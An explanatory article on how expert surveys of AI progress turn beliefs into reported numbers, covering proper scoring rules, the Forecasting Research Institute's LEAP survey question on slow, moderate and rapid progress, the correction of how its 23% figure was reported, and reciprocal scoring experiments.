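# How to ask experts about the pace of AI progress so that they report what they believe

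## What does a forecast question measure, and how can the answer miss the expert's belief?

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of evidence on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance. Researchers ask computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry for probabilities, dates or percentages, then publish a summary figure for policymakers and the public. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice back to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, and counts twelve major surveys between 2006 and the time of its writing. A more recent example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs roughly monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, in which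 339 experts took part.

The published figure can differ from what experts believe, although readers usually treat the two as the same. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress up to 2030 will be rapid. She interprets the question and chooses a number. The organisers score that number, or promise to score it once the outcome is known, and then combine it with everybody else's. Her 20% can turn into something else at any of these steps, sometimes without anyone making a mistake.

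### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a future event. For a yes/no event, a single number is enough. To score the forecast, the organisers need a resolution, meaning a rule or act that settles which answer was correct. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP writes detailed resolution criteria so that forecasters have less room to interpret a question differently and organisers can check accuracy later. LEAP pays experts a flat fee for each survey, plus prizes for accuracy that are meant to encourage truthful answers.

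Whether a prize encourages truthful answers depends on the formula used to score the forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, and to John McCarthy, who in 1956 first stated the general condition clearly.

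Brier's answer was the quadratic score. If the forecaster reports *r*, and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the penalty is (*r* − *y*)². Our expert believes the probability is 0.2. If she reports 0.2, she expects a penalty of 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16. If she reports 0.4, she expects 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.072 + 0.128 = 0.20. Multiplying out the brackets shows that, for any belief *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². She cannot change the first term, which reflects her own uncertainty about the event, and the second is zero only when *r* = *p*, so she minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting what she believes.

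The plain distance between *r* and *y*, without squaring, looks like an equally reasonable penalty, but it gives the same expert a reason to report 0 instead of the 0.2 she believes. Her expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − *r*) + 0.8 × *r*, which increases with *r*.

| Report by an expert who believes 0.2 | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
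| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, an expert who thinks rapid progress has a one in five chance minimizes her expected penalty by reporting zero. Under a proper rule, reporting her true belief gives her the best expected score, but unless the rule is strictly proper, other reports can do equally well. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a score that depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half. Under that rule, she can expect the same score whether she reports 0.2 or 0.4.

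As the table also shows, the quadratic score barely penalizes small departures from what an expert believes. Shading a report by five percentage points raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025. An expert with even a mild reason to shade her answer may accept that, and one who doesn't think hard about whether her probability is 20% or 25% loses almost nothing. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a report of zero for an event that then occurs brings an infinite penalty. Forecasting platforms use both rules. Waghmare and Ziegel list Good Judgment Open as a user of the Brier score and Metaculus as a user of the logarithmic score, and they point out that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently.

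### Why "rapid" is hard to score

This all assumes that someone can eventually record whether the predicted event happened, which is difficult for the pace of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that a forecast is usually not worth much unless its target is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. Chess met that standard. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the top human level in 1997. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no comparable scale for "high-level machine intelligence", the target of most earlier surveys.

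"Rapid" has no agreed scale either. It might refer to what AI systems can do or to their effects on the economy, and one can change quickly while the other changes slowly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast it will arrive. A question that doesn't define "rapid" therefore mixes answers about capabilities with answers about economic effects.

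An expert who answered a question in 2025 about the end of 2030 can't be scored for five years, and until then nobody can tell whether she is good at this kind of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A short-term benchmark question is easier to score because someone can soon look up the result. In late 2025, LEAP asked for the best accuracy that AI models would reach on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert predicted 14% for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* could then report that performance on benchmarks had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

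People who read the same few paragraphs describing a LEAP scenario disagree about whether it fits AI today, so they will probably disagree in 2030 about whether it fits then. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard judged that even the slowest scenario described something at or close to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work. One of the survey's authors replied in the comments that some people held the opposite view, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

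Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions account for only part of the disagreement over timelines, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A wide spread of answers therefore doesn't prove that the question was bad, because the experts may really disagree that much.

### Asking about votes instead

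One way around the missing outcome is to let a later vote of experts settle the question. FRI calls this intersubjective resolution; the plainer term here is panel resolution. It makes a score possible, and it also changes what the expert has to predict. Three forms of question are easy to confuse:

- A direct question asks for the expert's own probability of each scenario.
- A majority question asks for the probability that most of a panel, or its largest group, will choose a given answer.
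- A share question asks what percentage of a panel will choose a given answer.

Suppose the expert with a 20% belief in rapid progress now has only two options, "rapid" and "not rapid". She expects 85 of 100 panellists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15 if it is not. She would answer 20% to both the direct question and the majority question, because on these assumptions the majority is always right. The share question is more awkward because she expects either 85 or 15 votes for "rapid", but the form accepts only one number.

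The number she should report depends on how it is scored. With squared error, the expected penalty for a report *x* equals the variance of the uncertain quantity plus the squared distance from *x* to its mean, so the best report is the mean, which here is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 15 = 29. With absolute error, she lowers her expected penalty by moving her report toward whichever side holds more than half of the probability, so the best report is the median, which here is 15. The same belief therefore produces answers of 29% and 15%, neither of which is 20%.

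This also explains why the absolute penalty failed in the earlier table. A yes/no event with a probability of 0.2 can be treated as a quantity that is 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.2 and its median is 0. Under squared error, experts do best by reporting the mean, which is the probability. Under absolute error, they do best by reporting the median, which shows only that they think the event is less likely than not.

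The gap is just as large in an example from *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, a critic of LEAP who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. For a respondent whose belief is 23%, the best answer is 35% under squared error and 20% under absolute error. According to titotal, LEAP scored its question about progress scenarios on squared error. As titotal also points out, few respondents are likely to work out the best answer halfway through a long survey.

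In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than she did (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest relative error. She lost on those two scores because she reported a mean, and those scores reward a different kind of answer.

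Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how their answers will be scored or which feature of their belief to report, such as the mean or the median. Murphy and colleagues do the latter for many of LEAP's numerical questions, typically asking for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. But for some questions about the panel's own future answers, they ask for a single point estimate. Unless the instructions specify the feature or the scoring method, some experts will give a mean, others a median, and others the outcome they find most likely, and the organisers will average these different quantities together.

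### Combining the answers

The choice between mean and median also arises when the organisers aggregate the answers (combine them into one figure). If five experts answer a direct question with 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%, the median is 20% and the mean is 27%. Both describe the group correctly, but a headline will include only one.

Medians have another problem when a question has several scenarios. Suppose three experts give slow, moderate and rapid progress the probabilities 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 20/20/60. The medians for the three scenarios are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. Averages always add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues report averages for their scenario questions and medians for most others. They also weight the answers to make the respondents resemble the pool of people they invited, although they found that this barely changed the results. Such choices matter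 enough that AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* is devoted to their effect on a single 2023 survey of AI researchers.

### Wrong question, misreading and misreporting

Suppose a report puts the chance of rapid progress at 29%, but every expert in the survey privately believes it is 20%. There are three different explanations for the gap, and people who argue about surveys often confuse them.

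The organisers may have asked the wrong question. Suppose they asked experts for a share, scored the answers on squared error and published the result as a probability of rapid progress. Every expert read the question carefully, reasoned well and answered honestly, so 29% is a good answer to the question they were asked, but the report's reader has a different question in mind. A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this, because it gives experts a stronger incentive to report the number that the question asks for, which moves their answers further from the one that the reader wants.

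Capable experts may also misread the question. One forecaster on the LEAP panel admitted, in a comment on Bouchard's post, that he had mistaken a question about the panel's vote for one about the chance that a scenario would win it. titotal notes that LEAP's analysis left out a different question, on students' use of AI, because so many respondents had misunderstood it. Misreading can also hide the first problem. An expert who mistakes a share question for a direct one will write 20%, her true belief, while a colleague who holds the same belief but reads the question correctly writes 29%. Someone who sees only their answers can't tell whether they disagree about AI or understood the question differently.

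Finally, the expert may understand the question perfectly but have a reason to misreport her belief, such as wanting to win a forecasting contest or protect her reputation. Of these problems, only this one is strategic distortion, a gap between belief and report that arises because the expert gains from it. It is also the only one that a proper scoring rule is designed to reduce, and the rule can do so only if the prize outweighs what she gains by misreporting. Larger prizes do not fix a question about the wrong thing. They may persuade some respondents to read more carefully, but clearer wording is a cheaper and more direct way to prevent misreading.

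## What did the LEAP question on slow, moderate and rapid progress measure?

In November 2025, FRI reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. About three weeks later, it corrected its account of the question and reported that, based on the same answers, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that progress had been rapid.

### The panel and the question

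FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and tried to recruit people policymakers would be likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts in the first three waves: 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, with space for written reasons. Experts receive about $167 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

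One question in the first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". This is a share question. The form had no fourth option, so slow is still the best match if AI falls short of even the slow scenario.

FRI plans to resolve the forecasts by asking the panel a simpler question in December 2030: "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to ..." If LEAP is no longer available, FRI will recruit a similar panel. Murphy and colleagues classify this as "ground truth", and say in a note that no question in the first three waves uses intersubjective resolution. The label is fair if the question is read literally, as one about how the panel will vote, since anyone can count votes. But a reader who treats the answers as probabilities of rapid progress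 is using the panel's vote to judge what AI can do, which is intersubjective resolution.

The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. A capability counts if some system can do the task about as reliably as the people who did it professionally in 2025, and the computing costs no more than such a person's pay for the same time.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
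|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software | AI handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
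| Writing | Short stories are respectable; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels need only a publisher's normal editing | Novels reach the standard of the Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also work off-road |
| Household robots | Robots make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do these chores in any US home, as fast as most people | Robots do them in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

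Each scenario covers several areas of AI, and progress could easily match the rapid scenario in software but the slow one in robotics. One expert predicted roughly this, with rapid progress in most areas and moderate progress in robotics. Two panellists who agree on every fact in 2030 may therefore vote differently because they give the areas different weights. An expert who answers the share question has to predict that disagreement as well as the state of AI.

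On average, the experts put 23% on rapid progress, 28% on slow and about half on moderate. Their median answer for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 30%. Superforecasters put an average of 14% on rapid progress, and the public put 26%.

### How a share of votes became a chance

The paper that FRI released on 10 November described the question in several ways. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the summary that they had asked whether the average panellist would say, in 2030, that the world was in a given scenario, and in footnotes that they had asked for the probability that panellists would choose it. The actual wording appeared only in the appendix and the sections that reproduced the question. The main text presented the results as a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of slow progress.

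David Mathers, one of the forecasters who took part, cited the 23% in an online argument as a reason for Yarrow Bouchard to take AGI by 2030 more seriously. Bouchard read the paper and published a critique. At first it was mainly about the scenarios, because even the slow one seemed to require a great deal of AI and might anchor people's answers. On 14 November, Bouchard added the exact wording of the question and pointed out that FRI had reported a predicted percentage of panellists as a probability.

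Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, agreed in a reply to Bouchard's post that the results needed the qualifier "best matching" and promised to add it. He also defended calling them probabilities, saying that FRI was appealing to intersubjective resolution, but conceded that the paper had not made this clear.

On 20 November, Bouchard made the objection more precise with an analogy from elections. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote, his chance of winning the election might be 70% or 90%, not 55%, and we can't work out the chance from the predicted vote share alone.

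Mathers then admitted that he had mistaken the share question for a majority question. He largely withdrew his advice to Bouchard and considered his error decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. titotal, who describes Mathers as a superforecaster, doubts that he was the only one to make this mistake. Mathers's comment doesn't prove how he understood the question when he filled in the survey months earlier, but he is an experienced forecaster who had seen the full question and still described it wrongly.

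By 2 December, FRI had rewritten the results in the paper and in its forum announcement. In the new version, 23% is the share of panellists that the average expert expects to say AI is closest to the rapid scenario. Within days titotal published an analysis of the error, after checking the facts with Murphy and a co-author, Ezra Karger. In it, titotal distinguished three questions: FRI had asked a share question, described it in a footnote as a majority question, and reported the results in the main text as if it had asked a direct question.

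The correction made the published sentence match the question, but it couldn't show which question the respondents believed they were answering. They may not all have read it the same way. The question asked them to predict a vote, but a few lines later the introduction to the scenarios admits that people may disagree with the descriptions and asks respondents to choose the scenario that "you feel best represents your views". The full text runs to about three and a half pages, nearly all of it scenarios, and titotal notes that no reminder of the question follows them.

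The respondents' written reasons also fit titotal's suspicion that many of them gave their own probability, though they are weaker evidence. Murphy and colleagues print eight of these reasons as examples for this question. All eight are about AI or the hype around it, and none mentions how panellists will vote. One expert just gives a chance of roughly 35% that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. The examples don't prove that people misread the question, because FRI selected them and anyone predicting the vote would also have to think about AI first.

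### One belief, several correct answers

To see how much the form of the question matters, titotal reduces the scenarios to "rapid" and "not rapid" and takes an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. Suppose she expects the panel's most common answer to be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it is not. Her answer to the majority question has to cover both ways in which "rapid" could win:

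0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

She should answer 36%, although she thinks rapid progress has only a 23% chance. Most of the difference comes from the second term. She considers rapid progress unlikely, so the panel has many more chances to wrongly declare it than to miss it. If she expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, she should answer 28%. Her answer should be 23% only if she trusts the majority completely.

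For the share question, titotal assumes an expert with more faith in the panel. She expects 49 of 57 panellists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and, according to the post, 13 if it isn't. But with 13, the results would be 21 panellists under squared error and 13 under absolute error, while the post gives 20 and 11. Those results fit if she expects 11 votes, so the calculation here uses 11.

Under squared error, her expected penalty for predicting *x* votes is

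0.23 × (49 − *x*)² + 0.77 × (11 − *x*)²

This is smallest at the mean, *x* = 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 = 19.74, so she should predict about 20 votes, or 35% of the panel. Under absolute error she should instead report the median, which is 11 votes because she gives that outcome a 77% chance. That is 19% of the panel (titotal rounds this to 20%).

| Predicted votes for "rapid" (of 57) | Share of the panel | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
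|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19% | 332 | 8.7 |
| 13 | 23% | 301 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 35% | 256 | 13.6 |
| 49 | 86% | 1,112 | 29.3 |

The second row shows her answer if she mistook the share question for a direct one and entered her own 23%. That answer isn't the best one under either score.

The 36% from the majority question and the 35% from the share question rest on different assumptions, though the distortion looks the same. An expert who expects either 49 or 11 votes out of 57 also expects the majority to be right every time, so she would answer the majority question with 23%. Her answer to the share question rises to 35% only because she expects a minority of panellists to vote the wrong way.

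### Working back from 23%

A reader of LEAP's results has to work backwards from an expert's answer to her belief. Let *p* be the probability the expert gives to rapid progress, *h* the share of the panel she expects to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *f* the share she expects to vote "rapid" if it is not. If she reports the mean, as the squared score rewards her for doing, her answer is *s* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for her belief gives *p* = (*s* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*).

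| Votes for "rapid" that she expects if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" that she expects if it is not | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 19% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The third row uses the voting shares from titotal's example. An expert who expects those shares and answers 23% believes that rapid progress has about a 6% chance. The fourth row describes an expert who expects many panellists to avoid choosing "rapid" even when it applies, so her belief is higher than her answer. FRI's original sentence could therefore have overstated or understated the experts' belief, and we can't tell which from the 23% alone.

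The first row is the only case in which the original sentence would have been right, and Bouchard raised a puzzle about it. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of a technological leap so dramatic that nobody could dispute it, and otherwise expects no meaningful progress. Should she predict that 100% of panellists will choose "rapid", or 51%? If her forecast is scored by squared error, she should say 51%, the mean of the two possible outcomes. If it is scored by absolute error, she should say 100%. When the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, and experts report means, the share they expect to choose a scenario equals the probability they give it. But unanimity is very unlikely with these scenarios, because people already disagree about whether today's AI fits the slow one.

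Even if the panel is not unanimous in 2030, the share an expert expects to choose "rapid" equals the probability, in her view, that a panellist picked at random will choose it. If the respondents read the question correctly and reported means, LEAP's 23% is this probability. It depends on AI progress, but also on how people will interpret five years of news and who is still on the panel.

An expert's answer also sets an upper limit on her own probability of rapid progress. The votes she expects in the rapid case can't contribute more than her whole answer, so *ph* can't exceed *s*. If she expects at least half of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens, an answer of 23% means that her own probability is at most 46%. If every expert expects this, the same limit applies to the average. That leaves a wide range, but it excludes the view that rapid progress by 2030 is more likely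 than not.

### FRI's defence of the question

FRI gave titotal three replies. The first was that it wants to score its forecasters, because LEAP exists partly to find out, over the years, which groups forecast AI well. FRI can count votes in 2030, but it will have no agreed outcome to score a direct answer against.

titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, and the point is a good one. A survey that never checks its forecasters can't learn whom to trust. But the score would measure something other than skill at forecasting AI. Take two experts who both give rapid progress a 23% chance. One expects 49 votes for "rapid" if it happens and 11 if it doesn't. The other expects a more cautious panel, with 30 votes and 3. Under squared error, their best answers are 35% and 16%. They agree completely about AI, yet FRI will almost certainly give them different scores, and the difference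 will reflect what they think of their colleagues.

They also have to guess who those colleagues will be. According to the question text, the panel was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and any replacement panel would have the same make-up. The published averages give the two groups equal weight. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups, so the equal weighting probably has little effect on the result. Turnover could matter more, because the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

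A survey that scores forecasts can also ask experts for their own views. In the same first wave, FRI asked directly for the probability that AI's effect on society by 2040 would reach each level of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions from a leading brand of windshield wipers up to events on the scale of the rise of humans. FRI said it would never resolve this question because the subject was "inherently subjective". It asked for true beliefs and offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful reasons.

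Answers to that question have since been useful without being scored. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that when LEAP repeated the question in spring 2026, the experts who answered both times moved up by 0.20 of a level on average and the superforecasters by 0.39. This shows that the respondents' stated views of AI changed, though not whether the new answers are more accurate. A similar rise in answers to the share question would be harder to interpret, because experts might have changed their minds about AI or only about how the panel would vote.

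FRI's second reply was that a panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's. Karger gave the example of Bob, who will say in 2030 that progress has been rapid no matter what happens. If FRI asks Bob directly, it learns only his fixed opinion. If it asks him what his peers will say, and rewards him for being right, he has a reason to set that opinion aside and give a useful forecast.

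This is an advantage with a stubborn respondent like Bob, provided that he knows his peers well enough to predict them. It is also a good reason to let a panel in 2030 decide what happened, since its members will have five more years of evidence and one eccentric vote will hardly matter. But as titotal presents it, Karger was defending a version of the majority question, whereas FRI had asked for a share. The argument also doesn't show that a reader can work out an expert's view of AI from her prediction. titotal compares two people who both give a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". One believes that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it. The other has a very different view of AI but thinks that the panellists will answer at random. The formula above has the same problem, because it contains one known number and three unknown ones. To separate Bob's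 opinion from his prediction, researchers have to ask him for both.

Karger's last reply was that the paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on them. titotal agreed that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report, which covered 18 questions asked in the first three waves.

Four of the five findings hold up well without the pace question. They concern the size of AI's expected effects, the disagreement among experts, the gap between experts and the public, and the similarity between experts and superforecasters. On the gap with the public, the pace question even gave the opposite result, since the public's figure for rapid progress was slightly higher than the experts'.

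The remaining finding, that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies, depends more on the pace question. Murphy and colleagues supported this finding with three comparisons, and only the pace question was about general capabilities. The other two used forecasts of 2% growth in white-collar jobs by 2030 and a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help substantially to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues call what the company leaders' claims imply for that last comparison "somewhat unclear".

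Even so, the finding probably holds. Elon Musk had put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. If the average expert were anywhere near that confident about the rapid scenario, she would have to think that most of the panel would fail to notice it, because she expected it to get only 23% of the votes. Karger's reply therefore reasonably defends the paper's conclusions, but it doesn't justify quoting the 23% by itself, and titotal notes that FRI had cited the item twice in its announcement.

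### What LEAP has asked since

titotal counted two other questions in the paper that also asked for a percentage of the panel. One of them came in the second wave, which 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In the first wave, FRI had asked experts to name the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. It then turned the common answers into a list, with items such as making up plausible but false information, shallow reasoning, and a lack of long-term memory. For each item, the second wave asked what percentage of expert panellists would agree, by the end of 2030, that it was a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

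A share suits this subject better. Whether a weakness is "serious" is partly a matter of judgement, so readers may well want to know how far experts will agree, and are less likely to mistake a 40% answer for the chance that AI will have poor memory. But experts who think the vote will depend on a breakthrough still have to enter a single number.

By the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI had changed its AGI question to ask for the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability and,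 if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This majority question avoids the worst fault of the 2025 item. The vote either passes 50% or it doesn't, so the answer is a probability, and readers can report it as one as long as they include the condition. An expert who held the median views would put the chance of a majority vote by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so it would be wrong to say she expects AGI by that year.

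The answer also still depends on the panel's judgement as well as on AI itself. It is the year in which most panellists come to agree that a qualifying system exists, which could be well after one appears if they are slow to accept it, or before if they are easily impressed. FRI's argument about scoring is also weaker here, because a respondent who is right about 2050 will wait a long time for the result.

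The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary shows how easily such conditions get left out. The heading states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, and the panel's vote appears only in the text below. A footnote defines AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile.

The eighth wave also included a question about when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. An expert could answer that she thinks rapid progress is likely in 2035 but not in 2030, which the 2025 question could not record. Someone must still decide when the scenario has arrived.

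## Why ask experts to predict other experts, and when does that work?

FRI has to wait until December 2030 to score its panel on the pace of AI progress, and some questions never get an answer. For example, nobody can observe how many lives a policy would have saved if the government never adopted it. Reciprocal scoring measures how well forecasters predict other forecasters' forecasts, which organisers can collect within days, so they don't need the outcome.

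Researchers ask experts to predict other experts in the hope that the best way to predict careful people is to think carefully about the question. FRI's defence of its 2025 question about panellists' votes relies on a similar idea. But forecasters can also agree on a number just because each expects the others to give it. Which of these happens depends on what the other forecasters know, when they learn it and what they are rewarded for.

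### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the method in roughly these steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records of accuracy.
2. Divide them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
3. Let the members of each team share evidence and argue, then have each member submit a forecast.
4. Pay each member according to the squared distance between her forecast and the median forecast of the other team.

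A forecaster can't see the other team's answers, but she knows that its members are good forecasters. If she expects them to research the question and report what they find, her best strategy is to do the same, and they can reason the same way about her team. The method needs only one number from each person, whereas Bayesian Truth Serum asks for both an answer and a prediction of other people's answers.

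Experts rewarded for matching each other's answers can also settle on answers that take little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once everybody expects zero, nobody gains by working harder, and the same is true of 100 million. These lazy answers stop being stable if the others know that at least one of the three always does the work, and if everyone believes that serious work leads to the same answer. That last assumption is doubtful for the pace of AI, given how much disagreement Sarma and colleagues found among similar experts.

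Karger and colleagues list four things that could go wrong. A forecaster might expect the other team to be biased and copy that bias, keep quiet about evidence that the other team lacks, put in little effort, or collude with a friend on the other team. Their remedies are good forecasters, large teams, visible contributions to team discussions, and anonymity. They illustrate the advantage of large teams with an article in a language that few people read. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

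This works for information in an obscure article but not for secret information. An employee of an AI company may know how an unreleased model performs, and the other team may have no way to find out. Even if one of its members also knows, the team's median will hardly change unless that member can tell the rest. The employee therefore wins more by leaving her private knowledge out of her answer, even though it is what the people running a survey would most like to learn.

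### What the two experiments found

The first experiment tested whether people forecast less accurately when organisers score them against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in early June 2021 and kept 1,284 after checks on attention, speed and logic. Participants answered ten questions about 30 June, including Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes. For each question, they gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

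The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the money. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's 50th percentile. The second measure summed the squared errors of all five percentiles. Karger and colleagues rescaled both so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are more accurate. The table shows the median score in each group.

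| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the people scored on matching superforecasters did as well as those scored on outcomes (*p* = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. On the second measure, the group scored on outcomes did better (*p* = 0.03), but that measure favors narrow ranges. To minimize the total squared error of five percentiles, a person should enter her mean five times, which describes her uncertainty badly. In the median answers that Karger and colleagues report, the group scored on outcomes gave the narrower range on eight of the ten questions and the same range on the other two. For new Covid-19 cases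 in India, its range was about 74,000 to 158,000, while the other group's was 65,000 to 197,000. That group's lead on the second measure may therefore come from giving narrower ranges rather than better ones.

So reciprocal scoring motivated people about as well as ordinary scoring did. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey, with medians of 44 and 41 minutes. It is harder to tell whether participants reported their beliefs, because the experiment measured accuracy and had no independent record of those beliefs. The instructions also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

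The superforecasters' own incentives matter too. Participants read that the superforecasters would be trying to match one another, but according to Karger and colleagues' description of the groups, the superforecasters were competing for accuracy against real outcomes. The participants were therefore trying to match forecasts that were tied to the facts. In a survey about AI in 2030 or 2040, both groups might have only each other's forecasts to match.

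The second experiment had that closed design. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from Covid-19 with no change in policy, and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They worked for two weeks, alone for the first four days. Each forecaster earned a bonus for being close to the other team's median.

The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They ranked the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, estimating that it would save more than 40,000 lives. Later studies supported some of the ranking, such as the low position of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the most effective single policy. However,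 the orders in those studies were often less strict than the one the teams had assessed.

Nobody can check the policy forecasts directly, but the death forecasts can be compared with the country's reported totals. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but by 29 September the country had already reported just under 317,000, which was above even the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000. The two teams agreed on the ranking of the policies without ever speaking to each other, yet their forecasters, taken together, badly underestimated the deaths. The teams' agreement is useful evidence that the method gives repeatable answers, but those answers could still be wrong.

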